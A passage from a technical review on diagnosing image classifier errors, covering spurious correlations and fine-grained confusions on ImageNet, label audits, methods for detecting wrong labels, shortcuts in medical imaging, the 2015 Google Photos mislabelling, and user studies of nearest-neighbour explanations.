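| Unusual example | An untypical member of the true class resembles the predicted class | 7.9% | 4.4% |

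A second model, Greedy Soups, had similar proportions, with 12.9% of its errors in the spurious category.

Among ViT-3B's 378 errors, fine-grained confusions between ImageNet classes outnumbered spurious correlations by 4.6 to 1. If a heat map that highlights the background is three times as likely for a spurious correlation as for a fine-grained confusion, seeing one lowers those odds to about 1.5 to 1, so a fine-grained confusion is still the more likely explanation.

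These shares are only a rough starting point, because the reviewers judged errors by eye and didn't edit any pictures to test the causes. They could also call an error fine-grained just because the two classes looked alike, or spurious just because they didn't.

For some of the serious spurious errors, Vasudevan and colleagues also looked up the ten training images with the nearest embeddings. For an image misclassified as "dishwasher", eight of the ten showed piles of dishes with no dishwasher in view. For a hammer misclassified as "shovel", all ten showed shovels standing upright outdoors, and no other hammer in the validation set (ImageNet's standard test pictures) was upright or outdoors. The hammer's setting may have caused the error, but so may its shape, since an upright hammer has roughly the outline of a shovel. The embeddings came from a version of the network not yet trained on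 ImageNet, so they don't show exactly what the final classifier's head received.

The search also found exact copies of 797 of the 50,000 validation pictures in the training set, each with a different label there. The training label was also correct for 66% of the 331 copies that the researchers could check. If a classifier gives one of these pictures its training label, it may have memorised that label.

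### Sorting errors automatically

Expert review is slow, so Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, wrote a program that assigns each error to the first category that fits:

1. It accepts the answer if the predicted class covers the true one, or if the picture also contains the predicted object.

2. It calls the error fine-grained if both classes belong to the same one of 161 hand-made groups of similar classes.

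3. It retrieves the ten nearest training images in CLIP's embedding space. If any belongs to the predicted class's group, CLIP chooses the best name for the object from a list. If that name isn't an ImageNet class, the program concludes that the object had no class of its own.

4. It checks whether the picture is on the experts' list of unusual examples.

5. It calls the error spurious if the true and predicted classes appear together in more than one other picture.

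6. It leaves any remaining error unexplained.

Across 962 models, the share of each type of error depended strongly on the subject of the image. Fine-grained confusions made up as much as 88% of the errors on living things but at most 50% of those on man-made objects. For the best models, spurious correlations explained up to 15% of the errors on man-made objects. Fine-grained confusion is therefore a more plausible starting assumption for a misclassified insect than for a misclassified kitchen appliance.

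The program and the experts put 61% of ViT-3B's 378 errors in the same category, but they rarely agreed on which errors were spurious. The experts chose 52 and the program 31, with only seven in common. Two random selections of those sizes would share about four. When Peychev and colleagues inspected 85 disagreements, they found the experts' category clearly better in only 32, so the experts' judgement isn't a reliable standard either.

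Like the maps used to sort CLIP's errors, the program doesn't detect missing cues, so the share of ViT-3B's errors it classifies as spurious, about 8%, leaves out some errors caused by learned bias.

### What makes a picture hard

In *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) recorded properties of the pictures rather than causes of errors. Annotators compared each of the 50,000 validation pictures with three typical pictures of its class and marked which of 16 factors differed, such as pose, background or texture. The typical pictures were the ones a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the most confidence.

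After choosing the main factor for each picture, the researchers calculated an error ratio for more than 2,200 models:

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{\text{error rate on pictures with the factor}}{\text{error rate on all pictures}}$$

A vision transformer with 84% accuracy had its highest error rates on pictures with an unusual texture, a partly hidden object or an unusual subtype of the class. These rates were 2.02 to 2.11 times its overall error rate, so it misclassified about a third of such pictures. Background was the main difference in 29% of all pictures, but most models did comparatively well on those pictures.

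This pattern doesn't mean that backgrounds rarely mislead classifiers, because the annotators compared each picture only with others of its true class. They would mark a flower behind a fly as "background" whether or not the classifier associated flowers with bees. Wrong labels may also explain part of the pattern, because the original labels were about as accurate on each factor as the best models were.

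### New audits of the labels

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel the whole ImageNet validation set with the help of model suggestions. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the pictures showed objects from several classes, and 3.8% showed nothing from any ImageNet class. In an earlier relabelling of 625 classes, reported in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), roughly 40% of the pictures showed objects from several classes and roughly 5% showed nothing from any ImageNet class.

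Wrong labels are more common among apparent errors than among pictures in general. If $\pi$ is the share of all labels that are wrong, $f$ the share of pictures that a classifier gets "wrong", and $c$ the share of wrongly labelled pictures among which it does so, then the share of its apparent errors with a wrong label is

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this share using the new labels:

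| Pictures | Share with a wrong label |
|---|---|
| All validation pictures | 11.1% |
| Pictures that one ResNet-50 gets wrong | 28% |
| Pictures that all 66 ImageNet-trained classifiers get wrong | 61% |

Of the pictures that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, and only 11% had a correct label and a single labelled object. So if many different classifiers misclassify the same picture, an investigator should check its label before looking for a bias.

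Even these audits leave some doubt. For 14% of the pictures, an older relabelling and the new one differ on whether the original label is right. Under the older relabelling, the figures in the first and last rows would be 15.7% and 69%.

Current models can help with such audits but can't yet replace people. Guo flagged a label as wrong when two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both rejected it. On ImageNet pictures that are hard for classifiers, 86% of the flagged labels were wrong, and they included 68% of all the wrong labels. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult web photographs, this method flagged only one of the 14 wrong labels that a human annotator found.

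### Detecting wrong labels automatically

Some methods look for wrong labels in embeddings. SimiFeat compares each picture's label with those of its nearest neighbours in a pretrained network, and LEMoN does something similar with pairs of images and texts in CLIP. Other methods follow what a network predicts during training. One of these, the area under the margin (AUM), averages the lead of the recorded label $y$ over its strongest rival at $T$ points in training, as Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, describe:

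$$\text{AUM}(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(p_{t,y}(x)-\max_{c\neq y}p_{t,c}(x)\Bigr)$$

Here $p_{t,c}(x)$ is the network's confidence in class $c$ at point $t$. A low or negative average suggests a wrong label, because the network kept assigning higher confidence to another class.

A correctly labelled but difficult picture can also have a low average. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, try to separate the two cases with entropy, a measure of how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes. They add it up over training, with a sign for whether the network agrees with the label:

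$$\text{SEI}(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t\Bigl(-\sum_c p_{t,c}(x)\log p_{t,c}(x)\Bigr)$$

The factor $a_t$ is +1 when the prediction matches the label and −1 when it doesn't. If a picture is difficult but correctly labelled, the network usually learns to predict the label, so later positive terms offset the early negative ones. If the picture is mislabelled, the terms tend to stay negative.

Li and colleagues compared the methods on chest X-rays, using five radiologists' majority verdicts as the truth, and on small photographs that people had relabelled with natural mistakes. The scores are F1, which balances the share of flagged labels that are wrong against the share of wrong labels that the method flags:

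| Method | What it uses | Chest X-rays | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed entropy (SEI) | Training behaviour | 83.6 | 81.4 |
| AUM | Training behaviour | 80.3 | 74.5 |
| LEMoN | Embeddings | 79.4 | 78.4 |
| SimiFeat | Embeddings | 70.3 | 79.2 |
| Confident learning | Predicted probabilities | 68.9 | 67.6 |

The embedding methods beat AUM on photographs but not on X-rays, perhaps because pretrained networks represent everyday objects better than lungs. Signed entropy scored highest on both, though its inventors ran the comparison. Signed entropy could also make a wrong label look less suspicious when the network consistently predicts the other label with high confidence than when its predictions are uncertain. With two classes, a probability of 0.7 for the other label adds −0.61 to the sum, but a probability of 0.99 adds only −0.06.

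A misclassified test picture has no training record, so to check its label an investigator would have to use its neighbours or the predictions of networks that never trained on it. With either method, a bias can look like a wrong label. The fly on the flower has bees as neighbours and gets a low probability for "fly", so either method might flag its label even though it is correct.

Rare kinds of image are at particular risk of being wrongly flagged as mislabeled. In a small artificial example by Chibane and colleagues, one class made up 10% of the data, and a detector gave that class its lowest trust scores even though each class had five wrong labels. Calibrating the model, so that its confidence matched how often it was right, corrected this. Their main tests used tables and text, but an image detector could similarly flag the few white dogs in a training set, and deleting those images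 would make the bias worse.

### Shortcuts in medical images

In medical imaging, a spurious cue often comes from treatment or from how a hospital takes its images. Chest drains are the best-known example. Doctors treat many collapsed lungs with these tubes, so an X-ray that shows one often comes from a patient who has already been diagnosed. In 2020, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues reported in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* that about 80% of the collapsed-lung cases in their test set had a drain. Their model's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without, so it did worse on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

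The gap suggests that the model relied on the drains, but it could also arise because doctors often leave small collapses undrained, and small collapses are harder to see. Erasing the drain from an X-ray and classifying the image again would help distinguish the two explanations.

The evidence that classifiers rely on rulers in skin photographs is weaker. In 2018, Narla and colleagues wrote in *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* that their algorithm was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler. Dermatologists tend to measure lesions that worry them, so lesions photographed with rulers were more often malignant. Even a classifier that ignored rulers would show the same pattern. Showing that a classifier relies on rulers would require comparing its output for the same lesion with and without one.

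Winkler and colleagues made such a comparison in 2019 for another cue, the ink that surgeons use to mark skin. They tested a commercial melanoma classifier on 107 harmless moles. It wrongly classified 17 of them as melanoma when they were unmarked, 58 when they were marked with ink, and three after the researchers cropped the ink out. Since the moles were the same each time, this is strong evidence that the ink caused many individual errors. However, the classifier made fewer errors on the cropped pictures than on the unmarked ones, so cropping must have helped in some other way, perhaps by removing other distractions.

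In 2018, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained pneumonia detectors on X-rays from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from one system and 1.2% from the other. Networks correctly identified the source system for more than 99.9% of X-rays, and heat maps highlighted the metal markers that technicians place in the corner. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A detector trained on both systems had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those systems but 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital.

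This shows that the cue was available and useful, and the drop at the third hospital would be expected if the detector relied on it. But differences in patients or equipment could also lower the score, and none of these figures explains why the detector misread a particular X-ray. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues quote a similar warning from DeGrave and colleagues, who found in 2021 that COVID-19 detectors relied on confounding factors and failed in new hospitals. A hospital that checked only average accuracy could also miss problems like those in the earlier concept tests, such as an unfamiliar side view or too little dark skin in the training data.

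### Google Photos in 2015

In June 2015, the software developer Jacky Alciné posted a screenshot showing that Google Photos had labelled photographs of him and a friend, who are both Black, "gorillas". Google said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry". Yonatan Zunger, a senior Google engineer, apologised to Alciné on Twitter and said the company was working on which words to avoid in labelling pictures of people and on recognising dark-skinned faces better. Google also stopped the app from using the label "gorilla".

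Journalists later found the block still in place. In January 2018, *Wired* searched more than 40,000 pictures in Google Photos. The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", and Google confirmed that it had blocked these words. In May 2023, *The New York Times* ran a test with 44 pictures. Google Photos still failed to find gorillas, and so did Apple's photo app. Google told the newspaper that the benefit of such labels did not outweigh the risk of harm.

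The explanations came mostly from people who had worked at Google. Former employees told *The New York Times* that the training collection had too few photographs of Black people. Zunger said that contrast was difficult to process across skin tones and lighting, and that the app had earlier labelled people of all races as dogs. These accounts are plausible, but Google did not publish the data or tests that would confirm them.

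Outsiders can't determine from the screenshot or the press tests what caused the labels. Finding the cause would require the model as it was in 2015, the embeddings of the photographs, the head's weights and the training data. With these, an investigator could count how many dark-skinned people the training pictures showed and in what lighting, look up the photographs' nearest neighbours, and check whether brightening the photographs changed the label. Retraining with more pictures of Black people would test whether having too few contributed to the error. An investigator would also need to know how often the app made this error for people of different skin tones. The later searches can't help, because a blocked word returns nothing whether or not Google has corrected the model.

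Even full access might not reveal a single cause, because resemblance and skewed data could both contribute. Resemblance here means closeness in the network's embedding, not that the people in the photographs look like gorillas. A network trained on few dark-skinned faces gets little training signal for learning the features that identify them as human. It may rely instead on coarse properties such as overall darkness, which could place a photograph of a Black person near pictures of dark-furred animals. The skewed data would then have created the resemblance that produced the label. Adding more photographs of Black people might correct the error by training the network to use better features, so correcting it this way would not rule out resemblance as part of the cause.

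## How people judge errors when shown neighbours

When a classifier mistakes a fly for a bee, a person shown the ten nearest bees still has to decide what they reveal about the error. Researchers can test this by asking people three questions. The first is whether the label is wrong, which anyone who recognises a fly can often answer without thinking about the classifier. The second is whether the classifier will get a picture wrong. People might learn that it tends to fail on flies on flowers without knowing whether the flowers cause the errors, since hoverflies look like bees and also visit flowers. The third is why the classifier got the picture wrong, and only this question separates a look-alike error from a learned-bias error. Most of the evidence concerns the first question.

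### Is the label wrong?

Three studies by overlapping teams used almost the same task. Participants saw a photograph and a classifier's label for it, sometimes with an explanation, and said whether the label was right, yes or no.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked 320 people online to judge labels that a ResNet-34 gave to pictures. About half of them judged labels for ImageNet pictures of all kinds, and the rest judged labels for pictures of 120 dog breeds. Everyone saw the classifier's confidence, a definition of the label and three example pictures of the class. Some also saw a heat map, and others also saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class.

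In their 2022 study of part matching, Nguyen and colleagues gave the task to 709 people, half of whom did it with images of birds. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 60 people on birds and compared neighbours from the predicted class alone with neighbours from the five most probable classes.

People who accept nearly every label will do well on correct labels and badly on errors. It is therefore more informative to compare how often they accept each kind:

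$$\text{discrimination} = P(\text{accept}\mid\text{label right}) - P(\text{accept}\mid\text{label wrong})$$

A value of zero means people accept wrong labels as often as right ones. The table shows what this formula gives for the published results on unaltered photographs. Acceptance rates are in per cent, and discrimination is in percentage points.

| Pictures | Shown with the label | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Discrimination |
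|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects, 2021 | No explanation | 85.6 | 39.2 | 46.4 |
| | Heat map (GradCAM) | 89.1 | 40.6 | 48.5 |
| | Three neighbours | 89.3 | 36.7 | 52.6 |
| Dogs, 2021 | No explanation | 75.1 | 58.3 | 16.8 |
| | Heat map (GradCAM) | 77.9 | 60.5 | 17.3 |
| | Three neighbours | 79.6 | 67.0 | 12.6 |
| Birds, 2022 | No explanation | 89.9 | 58.8 | 31.1 |
| | Up to five neighbours | about 96 | 66.8 | about 30 |
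| | Neighbours with matched parts (CHM-Corr) | 86.0 | 46.6 | 39.4 |
| Birds, 2023 | Five neighbours, predicted class | 91.0 | 77.7 | 13.3 |
| | Five neighbours, one per likely class | 79.8 | 50.7 | 29.1 |

Neighbours helped people judge the classifier's labels for everyday objects. For example, the classifier labelled a bee eater as a lorikeet in a picture altered to fool it. The neighbours showed the lorikeet's blue and orange pattern, which bee eaters lack. Most of the benefit came from errors that the classifier made with less than 30% confidence. People rejected 88.6% of these with neighbours and 78.6% without. Neighbours made almost no difference to errors made with at least 80% confidence, of which people rejected 44.8% with neighbours and 43.2% without.

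Neighbours made the classifier's errors on dogs more convincing. When it labelled an Eskimo dog "malamute", the three nearest malamutes looked so much like the dog that people tended to accept the label. The same happened with some ImageNet classes, such as palaces and monasteries. However, some of the ImageNet "errors" that people accepted may have been correct. About 63% of the middling-confidence pictures that people misjudged when shown neighbours had debatable labels.

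Despite this, neighbours gave the best results on dogs when Nguyen and colleagues weighted the pictures by how common each kind is in practice. People shown neighbours were right 82.9% of the time, compared with 81.1% for a rule that accepts every label above a fixed confidence. About 71% of the dog pictures have confident, correct labels, and people shown neighbours accepted 97.5% of those labels. The neighbours helped by confirming correct labels, which isn't useful to someone investigating an error.

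People can reject more errors without understanding them better. One group saw heat maps from a program that finds the main object in a picture without using the classifier. This group rejected 46.2% of the wrong dog labels, more than any other group, but also accepted the fewest correct labels. Nguyen and colleagues think the poor maps made people distrust the labels.

Eleven machine-learning researchers also did the task on ImageNet pictures. The six who saw neighbours were right 76.7% of the time and the five who saw heat maps 68.0%, but groups this small give only weak evidence of a real difference.

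### Adding neighbours from other likely classes

Probable-Class Nearest Neighbours (PCNN), the method in the 2023 study, is meant to make neighbours less misleading by showing the nearest training image from each of the five most probable classes. In one of the study's examples, a classifier labelled an elegant tern "Caspian tern". When the neighbours shown are five Caspian terns, they all look like the bird in the picture, and a person who doesn't know about elegant terns has little reason to doubt the label. With PCNN, the person sees an elegant tern beside the Caspian tern and can compare them.

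Each participant judged 30 pictures from a set in which half the labels were wrong. People who saw only the predicted class rejected 22.3% of the errors, while those who saw PCNN explanations rejected 49.3%. The PCNN group also rejected more correct labels, but they weren't simply more suspicious, because their discrimination was higher too (29.1 points, compared with 13.3).

Nguyen and colleagues report that overall accuracy rose from 54.6% to 64.6%. Part of this gain comes from chance differences in the pictures, because errors made up 53% of those the first group saw and 50% of those the second group saw. Giving right and wrong labels equal weight reduces the gain from 10 points to about 8. A later talk by the team, *Probable-class Nearest-neighbor Explanations Improve AI & Human Accuracy*, adds a result for dogs, where accuracy rose from 63.6% to 69.2%.

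PCNN could make people less accurate in ordinary use. The bird classifier was right 88.6% of the time, so people who accepted every label would be right equally often. If they instead accepted and rejected labels at the same rates as in the study, they would be right about 83% of the time with neighbours from the predicted class and about 76% with PCNN.

This drawback matters less to someone who already knows that the label is wrong. For them, the list is useful mainly because it usually includes the true class. The study's ResNet-50 ranked the correct species first for 85.9% of test pictures and in the top five for 97.5%, so for about 82% of its errors, one of the five neighbours would show the correct species. An investigator who also knows the true class can search that class directly, as in the procedure for comparing neighbours from both classes.

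The paper also overstates how often people accepted errors in the 2022 study. It gives the rate as 81.5%, but people shown ordinary neighbours accepted 81.5% of all labels, right and wrong, and 66.8% of the wrong ones.

### Marking the parts that match

In the 2022 study, people who saw no explanation rejected 41.2% of the wrong bird labels. The rate was 33.2% for people who saw ordinary neighbours and 53.5% for people who saw neighbours with boxes marking five pairs of matching patches. But each group judged a different classifier, with different pictures and errors, so the explanations may not be the only cause of these differences.

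A fairer comparison used the same classifier and neighbours, with and without the boxes. On birds, people were 69.7% accurate with boxes and 65.7% without them for CHM-Corr, and 67.6% and 64.1% for EMD-Corr. On ImageNet objects, hiding the boxes made no clear difference, and people who saw no explanation were the most accurate, at 81.6%.

In one case, both kinds of classifier labelled a phoebe "olive-sided flycatcher". All four people who saw ordinary neighbours accepted the label, and all three who saw matched parts rejected it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest two reasons for results like this. The part-matching neighbours were more varied, so some looked less like the bird in question. Some of the boxes also lay on the background, which may have made people doubt the label.

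Boxes on the background can indicate a spurious cue, but the participants only answered yes or no, so the study can't show whether any of them interpreted the boxes that way. Background boxes might also have led them to reject a correct label, since a classifier can match some background patches and still rely mainly on the bird.

### Will the classifier get it wrong?

Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, asked 149 people to predict a classifier's mistakes. The classifier decided whether a picture had to do with baseball, and most of the other pictures showed other sports. Participants judged three blocks of 20 pictures. For each picture, they gave their own answer, predicted the classifier's answer and then saw the classifier's actual answer. In the last two blocks, one group also saw the picture's four nearest neighbours. The researchers found these neighbours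 after compressing each embedding from 4,096 numbers to two, which can change which pictures are closest.

In the final block, people shown neighbours correctly predicted 14.3 of the classifier's 20 answers, compared with 12.8 for people not shown them. This difference is statistically clear, but the researchers had chosen the pictures so that the classifier was right on 14 in every block. Someone who knew nothing about the classifier and always predicted a correct answer would therefore have scored 14, only slightly less than people shown neighbours.

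Neighbours helped most when they belonged to the class the classifier chose, and made people's predictions worse when few of them did. People seem to have often predicted the most common class among the neighbours. This strategy would work well with embeddings from the penultimate layer, where neighbours usually belong to the class the classifier chose. But someone could correctly predict the classifier's answer for the fly on the flower this way without considering whether the bees have a similar body or a similar background.

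Some participants formed ideas about causes. One first thought that the classifier relied on bats and gloves, and later decided that the field and the players' uniforms mattered more. The researchers could have edited the pictures to test whether the classifier had learned to rely on the setting, but they analysed such comments for themes and didn't check whether they were true.

### When similar examples make an error look right

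Neighbours can also change what people see in the picture. Glasgow and colleagues found that people who saw no neighbours answered the baseball question correctly themselves about 98% of the time. The group shown neighbours was 98.9% accurate in the first block, before seeing any, and 92.4% and 93.4% accurate in the next two. For one picture, 56% of the people with neighbours answered correctly, compared with 99% of those without. According to the published abstract of *Won’t you see my neighbor?*, accuracy suffered most when the neighbours included pictures from the wrong class.

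Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, found a related effect in two experiments with 349 people. They paired a neural network with a program that explains each answer by retrieving similar examples. When people saw the examples, they judged the network's misclassifications to be more correct. The experiments also varied the network's error rate. Above about 4%, people trusted the network less and considered it less reasonable.

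Neighbours can rightly make an error look more reasonable. If a sloppy 9 really resembles the 4s in the training set, the viewer learns something true about the picture by seeing them. But similar examples could have the same effect when the resemblance played no part in the error. After looking at ten furry bees on yellow flowers, an investigator may find a misclassified fly's hairs more bee-like than before, and may decide that the classifier was misled by the insect's appearance when it had relied on the petals. None of these experiments tested for this mistake, but a simple precaution is to have someone judge the insect, cropped from its background, before they see any neighbours or the predicted label.

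People who know the subject may be harder to mislead. An entomologist who checks a fly's eyes and antennae is less likely to be swayed by its hairs. In the 2021 study, people who said they already knew a dog breed did no better with neighbours than people who didn't (56.4% against 57.8%), but self-reported knowledge is a weak measure of expertise. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) studied the effect of expertise directly, using ordinary handwritten digits and numerals from Kannada, an Indian script. According to the paper, very few user studies had compared people with different levels of knowledge.

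### Correcting the picture by hand

People can also try to explain an error by changing the picture. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) gave 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a network had misclassified. The students saw both the correct label and the network's label, such as a 5 labelled as a 3, and then edited the digit so that the network would label it correctly. Half the students were told to make the smallest possible change. Another five students edited 30 misclassified doodles of objects such as helicopters and pizzas.

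The researchers compared these edits with the output of four programs. The simplest program, Min-Edit, looks for an altered picture $I'$ that minimises

$$\bigl(p_t(I')-p^*\bigr)^2 + \lambda\sum_i |I_i-I'_i|$$

where $p_t$ is the network's probability for the true class, $p^*$ is the probability it should reach, and the sum measures how much the pixels change. The larger $\lambda$ is, the more the program favours small changes.

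People changed far more of each digit than Min-Edit and two of the other programs did, even when told to change as little as possible. When the network labelled a helicopter "mushroom", people drew rotor blades, while the programs altered a few pixels in ways that were hard to see. The network was also more confident about the human edits, averaging 0.94 for digits and 0.71 for doodles, while no program averaged above 0.66 for digits or 0.34 for doodles. The researchers averaged all the human edits of a picture before making these comparisons, which may have made the averaged edit look more typical than any one person's drawing.

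Delaney and colleagues conclude that people explain an error by changing the picture to look more like a typical member of the true class. This is a sensible way to correct a label, but it doesn't identify the cause of the error, and neither does adding a concept to an embedding.

The students also added things more often than they erased them. This could be a problem when something already in the picture causes the error. A person who corrects the fly on the flower by drawing larger eyes might get the right label without finding out that removing the flower would have been enough. The digits and doodles had no backgrounds, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would think to change a background.

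Earlier tests of counterfactual explanations on images give little further guidance. Goyal and colleagues tested their method of swapping regions between images on 26 people. Participants' accuracy was 77.8% with the swapped regions marked, 74.3% with another kind of highlighting and 71.1% with no explanation. Delaney and colleagues point out that these differences are not statistically significant by the usual standard.

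They also describe a much larger study by Cai and colleagues, in which 1,150 people drew objects for a classifier to recognise. When it failed, seeing examples from the class they had meant to draw improved people's ratings of how well they understood the system, but seeing similar drawings from other classes did not. Cai and colleagues measured how well people felt they understood the classifier, while the PCNN study measured how often people caught its errors. An explanation could improve one without improving the other, so this result does not necessarily contradict PCNN's success.

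### Why did it get it wrong?

None of these studies asked people to name the cause of an error and then checked their answers. Delaney and colleagues came closest. Their participants had to think about what would correct the label, but the researchers compared the participants' edits with edits made by programs, not with a known cause. In the planted-bias studies, the researchers knew what was wrong with each classifier, but the participants rated whole classifiers instead of explaining single errors.

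Researchers could directly test whether seeing neighbours helps people identify the cause of an error. They could collect errors from a classifier with a planted bias, such as one that associates water with waterbirds, and edit the background and the bird separately to establish which caused each error. Participants would see the original picture, with or without neighbours, and choose whether the background or the bird was the cause.

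The choice of errors would strongly affect people's scores. If four out of five were look-alike errors, a person who always gave that answer would score 80%. The set would also need pictures in which the obvious clue is misleading, such as a landbird on water that still gets the wrong label on a grey background. Without them, people could score well by blaming the background whenever the neighbours share it, which is the habit that makes neighbours risky as evidence. The study would also need a group that sees only the misclassified picture, since people can often guess that water or a flower is to blame before they see any neighbours.
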